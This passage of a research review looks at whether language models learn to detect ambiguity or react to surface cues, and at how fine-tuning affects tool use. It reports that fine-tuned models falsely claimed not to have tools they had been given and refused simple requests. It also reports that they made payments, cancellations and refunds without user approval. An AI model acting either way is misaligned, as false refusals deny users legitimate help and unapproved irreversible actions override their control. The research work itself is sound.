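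That experiment rewarded the general quality of the conversation, so its results may be less informative about clarification. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained with a role-playing model but rewarded recovering missing details, and their gains did carry over to people.

### What questions cost real users

In the image study by Pranav M R and colleagues, people could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions and each round took 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained model. But the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. People therefore read and wrote more text overall, so counting questions alone would overstate how much effort the training saved.

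Both assistants kept asking until the person stopped, so the study compares better questions with worse ones but doesn't show whether either works better than guessing. A simulated test also measured guessing. When allowed to ask one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details and the untrained model 28%. Without questions, they recovered 14% and 15%, so training improved how much the model learned through conversation but didn't make its guesses more accurate.

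*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that people with questions about their own health valued being asked for context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

People may check the final answer less carefully after answering clarifying questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half first answered two clarifying questions for each decision. They generally disagreed that answering took much extra effort, rating it 2.8 out of 7, and were more satisfied with the assistant than the other half. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for people who weren't asked anything.

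The researchers had prepared the responses in advance, and two of the three that each person saw broke a stated requirement. People accepted 52% of these faulty responses unchanged after clarification and 39% without it. If those rates held elsewhere, clarification would have to reduce wrong answers by a quarter for people to accept no more of them than they would without it.

A quarter is probably too high, because some people rejected a faulty response for reasons other than the mistake. Without clarification, the assistant had to guess people's preferences, and they more often asked for changes to suit those preferences. People identified the actual mistake in 30% of faulty responses after clarification and 38% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

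People who had answered the assistant's questions were more likely to accept a response with a mistake if the mistake was on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it was elsewhere (43%). In one case, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves and followed that preference, but recommended a lock that would arrive a week after the deadline.

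## Whether models detect ambiguity or react to surface cues

A fine-tuned model that asks "Which restaurant do you mean?" at the right moment may have worked out that the request fits two restaurants, or it may have reacted to the word "there" because most training requests containing that word were paired with a clarifying question. If researchers build the test the same way as the training data, a model can score well for either reason.

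The detection hypothesis is that the model compares the possible interpretations of a request and determines whether they call for different responses. The cue hypothesis is that it asks for clarification when a request has features that were associated with the "ask" label in training. Four tests can help distinguish these hypotheses.

| Test | If the model detects ambiguity | If it reacts to cues |
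|---|---|---|
| Clear requests with the same kind of wording as ambiguous ones | It answers them | It asks about them |
| One request after two contexts, only one of which settles it | It asks in one case and answers in the other | It does the same in both |
| A kind of ambiguity that was not in the training data | It asks | It guesses, as it did before training |
| A simple classifier that gets only superficial features, such as length and word counts | The classifier does much worse than the model | The classifier does about as well |

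A model can also detect one kind of ambiguity and rely on surface cues for another. The classifier test is a check on the data. If a word-counting classifier scores as well as the model, the model may still be detecting ambiguity, but its score isn't evidence that it is.

The test with two contexts needs care, because the context can contain cues too. If the clear conversations mention one restaurant and the ambiguous ones mention two, a model can pass by counting restaurants. This constructed set avoids that problem:

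| Earlier message | "Book the Italian place for Friday" | "Book the Mexican place for Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| "Luigi's is Italian, Rosa's is Mexican and Bruno's is Mexican." | Clear | Ambiguous |
| "Luigi's is Italian, Rosa's is Italian and Bruno's is Mexican." | Ambiguous | Clear |

The two cases in each column form a minimal pair. They share the same request, and changing one word of the earlier message makes that request ambiguous or clear. Each message and each request appears once with each label, so getting all four cases right requires matching the request to the message, which a classifier that adds up scores for individual words can't do.

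### How a shortcut forms

Fine-tuning can favor a surface cue even if the model could already detect some ambiguity. Suppose the model's own judgment is right 80% of the time, while a cue in the wording matches 95% of the training labels. If the model relies on its judgment, the average SFT loss for choosing between asking and answering is at best −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2, or 0.50, compared with 0.20 if it relies on the cue. A model that combined the two would still follow the cue whenever they disagreed. If researchers add clear requests that contain the cue until it matches only 70% of the labels, the loss from relying on the cue rises to 0.61, which is higher than the loss from relying on the model's judgment.

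In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a cue of this kind. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples based on facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording neutral. In one pattern, for example, they wrote only that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country.

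They then changed the sentences and measured how often the models still completed the facts correctly. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Change to the wording | Pattern used in training for this type of fact | Pattern from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
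| Rephrased sentence | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model gave the trained answer just as often when antonyms changed the meaning of the sentence. For example, an antonym version of "Where is Paris located?" is "Where is Paris undefined?", which has no sensible answer. When questions about the same facts used a sentence pattern from another topic, however, the model got fewer than half of them right. The smaller models had similar drops, so a larger model didn't solve the problem. But the pattern alone wasn't enough, since random words with the right parts of speech usually didn't produce the trained answer.

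Every type of fact had exactly one pattern, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can create such links but doesn't measure how often it does. Clarification data could easily have the same weakness. If one prompt produces all the ambiguous requests and people wrote the clear ones, a model may be able to tell them apart by sentence pattern alone.

### Refusals that spread in EffectWorld

A shortcut can also form by accident. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. Each tool is labeled as only reading data, changing it, or doing something irreversible. A program replays the model's tool calls and checks the outcome, so the scores don't depend on a judging model.

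One study fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with LoRA on about 3,000 office tasks, each solved in two formats, and 15,000 public tool-use conversations. The model's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on new tasks of the kinds it had trained on. But its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 31.4% on requests written by the BFCL benchmark's developers.

Before fine-tuning, the model called a tool on all 400 simple BFCL requests. Afterwards, it made no call on 374 of them, and in 255 of those cases it said it didn't have access to the tool it had been given. Kovalenko and Redchych traced the refusals mainly to the public data, where about 780 conversations from one source contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that…". The office data also included an arithmetic question answered without a tool, and the model had apparently extended the refusals to any request that looked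 like a calculation. The office tasks didn't reveal this problem because each one either needed a tool or was plainly off-topic.

When the researchers removed 1,751 conversations with such refusals, dropped the arithmetic question and limited other examples without a tool call, BFCL accuracy recovered to 84.8. The model trained on the unfiltered data had scored 95.8 on BFCL's irrelevance requests, where the right response is to make no call, compared with 88.8 for the untrained model. On those requests alone, a model that refused almost everything would have looked like an improvement. Stock clarifying questions could similarly spread to clear requests, and a test with only ambiguous requests would not reveal it.

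### Declining for the right reason

The filtered data made the model call tools too often, and its irrelevance score fell to 75.0. Kovalenko and Redchych tried to fix this by adding two kinds of examples. In one version, they took 299 office tasks and removed the tool each one needed, so that the model had to decline. In the other, they gave the model tools that were on the right topic but couldn't do the task.

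They also tested the models in an online shop whose 17 tools had never appeared in training. The last column counts the payments, cancellations and refunds that, in 547 tasks, the model made without the user's approval.

| Training | BFCL irrelevance | Shop tasks completed | Unapproved actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 74.4% | 7 |
| Filtered data | 75.0 | 82.6% | 24 |
| With declines when the tool is absent | 75.0 | 77.9% | 42 |
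| With declines when a similar tool is present | 89.6 | 73.9% | 64 |

Learning to decline when a tool was absent didn't help on BFCL, where requests come with a tool that appears relevant. The score stayed at 75.0 on the irrelevance requests written by BFCL's authors and fell from 74.4 to 66.4 on those contributed by users. For example, when asked for an external rate of return, a fine-tuned model called a tool that calculates the internal rate. The examples with similar tools restored the score on the authors' requests because they showed the same cue as the test. But on the users' requests, the score rose only from 74.4 to 77.6, below the untrained model's 81.1.

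The training targets for these declines were the untrained model's own replies, so the model could already decline such requests. The new examples mostly restored an ability that earlier fine-tuning had damaged.

Both kinds of example had side effects. The model trained with absent tools also replied less often to emails that didn't exist, and its success on those tasks rose from 19% to 58%. It may have generalized sensibly, or it may have learned to do less. The second explanation fits the smallest models better, since Falcon3 3B's average number of tool calls per shop task fell from 6.2 to 0.01 after the same training.

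### Asking which contact the user means

In some new office tasks, the user gives a first name that two people in the address book share. Nothing in the wording of the request shows that it is ambiguous. The training data had examples of asking for a missing meeting time, but none of asking which of two contacts the user meant.

Kovalenko and Redchych tested ten versions of the Qwen model on these tasks, and all of them, including the untrained one, scored 0%. The version trained on the unfiltered data invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting tasks, about as often as if it had picked at random. This is strong evidence that learning to ask about one kind of gap doesn't automatically teach a model to ask about another.

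The test format may partly explain the failures. The published results for these tasks come from a mode in which the model can look up a contact and use the first match in the same turn, before it sees that there are two matches. The untrained model never chained calls this way and still scored 0%, so the format can't be the whole explanation. A fairer test would make the model read the search results before acting.

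Asking for missing values may have transferred better. On BFCL conversations that withhold a required parameter, the success rate rose from 15.5% before training to 22.5% after training on the filtered data. But it also rose on ordinary BFCL conversations, from 26.0% to 35.5%, so the model may have become better at handling conversations in general.

The model also learned to get approval before irreversible actions, but it did so mostly with the office tools. In the shop, the untrained model took fewer unapproved actions than any version trained only with SFT. Training on the filtered data also raised the number of unapproved actions by Qwen3 1.7B, Phi-4-mini and Falcon3 3B from one or two each to between 6 and 45. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the habit depended on tool names. They tried stating each tool's effects in its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the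 office examples, but this reduced the Qwen3 4B model's unapproved actions only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance.

### Preference pairs did not supply the missing skill

If a model has learned the wrong cue, examples of its mistakes might correct it. Kovalenko and Redchych built 7,580 pairs covering 18 kinds of mistake, including acting on a guess when the model should have asked. Starting from the model trained on filtered data, they trained for 300 more steps with DPO or one of two methods that directly lower the probability of the bad action. A control model got 300 more steps of ordinary SFT instead.

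| Further training | Office tasks, including new kinds | Shop tasks | Ambiguous contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 81.3% | 83.7% | 0% |
| DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 0% |
| Unlikelihood training | 77.8% | 62.9% | 0% |
| Negative preference optimization | 77.4% | 71.3% | 0% |

None of the three completed more tasks than the control, although DPO reduced the number of unapproved actions in the shop from 24 to 5. The paper concludes that the learning comes from positive examples. This doesn't contradict the gains from preference training in *DiaTool-DPO*, where the training pairs showed the same kind of gap that the test measured. In EffectWorld, no pair showed a question about two contacts with the same name, so the model had to generalize.

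### The same question after different conversations

The dataset behind *It Depends* comes close to the test with two contexts. A user asks "Why can it fly?" after a conversation about a helicopter and a drum, or about a helicopter, an owl and a drum. In the first conversation "it" can only mean the helicopter, but in the second it could also mean the owl.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on questions about flying and tested it on seven other properties, such as being sweet or loud. The share of acceptable replies to ambiguous questions rose from 13% to 96%. The training also carried over to a different kind of ambiguity. When asked to define words with several meanings in French, the model acknowledged more than one meaning 98% of the time, up from 15%.

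A habit of asking or hedging would produce the same results as detecting ambiguity. The test of the trained model used only questions that stayed ambiguous, and any clarifying question counted as acceptable, so a model that always asked would have scored 100%. After training, 60% of the model's replies were clarifying questions and 36% were hedged. The vocabulary test also contained only words with more than one meaning.

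*It Depends* doesn't report how the trained model handled the clear conversations, such as the one about the helicopter and the drum. Even with those results, the model could be reacting to the number of things mentioned, because the clear conversations mention two and the ambiguous ones mention three. Giving each clear conversation a second object that can't fly would remove this cue.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

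Fine-tuning may not need to teach detection if models can already recognize ambiguity. Su and Cardie tested this in *Knowing but Not Showing* with ten models: six OpenAI models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, two versions of Claude 3.5 and two of Qwen2.5. They gave each model the same AmbigQA questions in two settings. In the first, the prompt defined ambiguity and asked the model to judge whether the question was ambiguous. In the second, the model had to answer the question, and GPT-5 nano checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question.

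The table gives a selection of the results without retrieved passages. The bottom row averages all ten models.

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
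| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Average of ten | 61.9% | 49.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity but rarely act on it. The models did judge questions ambiguous far more often than they asked for clarification. But they also called about half of the clear questions ambiguous, so much of their apparent recognition came from a tendency to call any question ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B hardly distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones.

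Acting on these judgments wouldn't have helped much either. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about 434 of the 575 ambiguous questions and 220 of the 425 clear ones, for an F1 of 0.71. Always asking would have scored 0.73. AmbigQA's unreliable labels probably make the models look worse than they are, but label errors alone are unlikely to explain why GPT-4.1 judged about half of the clear questions ambiguous.

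When given retrieved Wikipedia passages, the models asked for clarification even less often, with the average rate on ambiguous questions falling from 1.2% to 0.4%. The share of clear questions that the models called ambiguous also fell, from 49% to 38%, while the share of ambiguous questions they called ambiguous fell only from 62% to 59%. On average, then, the models distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones somewhat better with the passages.

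Su and Cardie suspect that the models treated the passages mainly as a sign that a question could be answered, without reasoning about its interpretations. GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite on clear rewrites of ambiguous questions, labeling 87% of them ambiguous with passages and 56% without them. If the passages were retrieved for the original questions, they may have covered several interpretations, and the model may have responded to that variety even though the rewrites made the meaning clear.

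These models are old, but GPT-5.6 Sol's needless questions on ClariEdge suggest that newer models can still be too quick to label a request ambiguous when prompted to look for ambiguity.

### Looking for ambiguity inside the model

Researchers have also looked for signs of ambiguity in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a request. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from those numbers. If a probe can identify ambiguous questions before any clarification training, fine-tuning may only need to teach the model to use information it already has.

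In the same work that tested INFOGAIN as a detector, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The probes classified 91% to 95% of AmbigQA questions and 94% to 97% of SituatedQA questions correctly. One neuron was enough to get most of this accuracy with Mistral and Gemma, and three were enough with Llama. The same neurons worked on both datasets.

The clear questions in these tests were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with details added. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" became "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" A probe could therefore do well by measuring question length. The researchers compared their probes with prompts and with INFOGAIN, but not with a classifier based only on word count.

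Their method may even have made question length easier to detect, because it averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a question. Some language models have a few neurons with a huge value at the first token and small values elsewhere. If that value is 400, the average is about 40 for a question of ten tokens and 31 for one of thirteen. A neuron like this would separate short questions from long ones in any dataset. It would also fit the finding that the signal appears in the first few layers, where a model has processed little of a question's meaning. Comparing questions of equal length would test this possible explanation.

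Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changed the replies. Adjusting only the one to three selected neurons made the models decline to answer or ask for clarification on 13% to 52% of the ambiguous AmbigQA questions that they had previously answered. But the researchers derived the adjustment by comparing ambiguous questions on which the model had withheld an answer with clear questions, so it may represent withholding an answer more than it represents ambiguity. They applied it only to ambiguous questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would also make the models withhold answers to clear ones.

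Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, did compare the effects on ambiguous and clear sentences. They started with pairs of an ambiguous sentence and a clear rewrite, and computed the average difference between their activations at each layer:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h(x_i^{\text{amb}}) - h(x_i^{\text{clear}})\Big)$$

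Here *h* is the activation vector and *N* is the number of pairs. Adding *v* to the activations made the models more likely to judge a sentence ambiguous. The effect was weak, though somewhat larger for sentences that really were ambiguous, and *v* contains every consistent difference between the two halves of the pairs, including any difference in length. In one example, adding *v* made a model call a question about the "current Dalai Lama" slightly ambiguous, on the grounds that different people have held the title.

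They also guided fine-tuning with these directions to make the models' confidence more accurate. On AmbigQA, Llama 3.3 70B's calibration error fell from 0.543 to 0.127 with ordinary LoRA, to 0.136 with random directions, and to 0.090 with the ambiguity directions. Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning itself. Nikas and colleagues caution that they may not have found representations of ambiguity as such.

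A model can also contain information about an ambiguity without asking about it. Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) report this in *FinInteract* for questions about company revenue whose answers depend on an accounting rule. General Electric's revenue, for example, is $67.95 billion by one reading and $26.79 billion by another. No model they tested asked which reading the user meant, although their probes of four open models indicated that those models represented this category of ambiguity. There were only nine such questions, and the human annotators never asked about the rule either.

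### Creating detection or releasing it

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on financial questions. Afterward, it asked for clarification on 100% of questions, up from 55%, and asked about the right category on 69%, up from 25%. The improvement in choosing the right category shows that the model learned something about what to ask. But because every test question was ambiguous, the increase in how often it asked could reflect either detection of ambiguity or a habit of always asking.

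The speed of learning is also hard to interpret. On some datasets, models have learned to ask well from 50 to 150 examples, which would make sense if they could already detect ambiguity and only had to learn that asking was allowed. But models can learn an obvious cue, such as a second item in a list, just as quickly. When Cao and colleagues removed easy cues from their image questions, two of their three models stayed close to chance. Those two models either couldn't already detect the ambiguity or needed more examples to learn to use that ability.

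Researchers could test whether clarification training creates the ability to detect ambiguity or teaches a model to use an ability it already has. They would run the same probe on one model before and after training, using ambiguous and clear requests of equal length. If the probe works equally well both times but the model asks for clarification more often, the model has learned to use an existing ability. If the probe also improves, training has probably created or strengthened that ability. The three groups above probed only models without clarification training, so their results cover only the "before" measurement.

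### How far the transfer results go

The best evidence that trained models detect ambiguity is that they do well on requests that differ from their training data, which would be hard if they had only memorized particular words. ClariEdge's models kept most of their accuracy on look-alikes in banking and telecoms, and AskToAct recovered missing details for tools that weren't in its training data. On datasets other than AmbigQA, APA usually beat training on human labels.

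In all three results, though, the models could have relied on broader cues. ClariEdge used the same process to make its training data and its new test requests. AskToAct asked more needless questions when the tools were unfamiliar. APA's test sets contain short factual questions much like its training data. In When2Call, training on one model's phrasing may have affected which prepared reply was chosen, since that same model wrote the replies.

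Models may detect some kinds of unclear request better than others. Huang and colleagues argue that ambiguity tends to be visible in a request because its wording supports competing readings, while a missing fact leaves no such trace. A model can find ambiguity by reading closely, but it has to know what the task needs to notice that a fact is missing. ClarifyCoder asked for clarification on 76% of incomplete programming problems but only 49% of inconsistent ones, even though it had trained on both.

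The evidence best fits the view that models learn to detect the kinds of gap their training data contains, and can then detect them in new subjects and with new tools. It doesn't show that they can generally notice when a request has more than one interpretation. The clearest counterexample is the result on ambiguous contacts in EffectWorld, although it comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may generalize better.

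Several tests that could settle this question would take little effort. Researchers could measure how well a word-counting classifier like Khebour and Krishnaswamy's separates ambiguous requests from clear ones in each major dataset. They could leave one kind of edit out of training, for example by training on deleted details and testing on contradictions. They could also test a fine-tuned model on both halves of pairs like the restaurant example. If a pair counted as correct only when the model asked about the ambiguous request and answered the clear one, a model that always or never asked would score zero.
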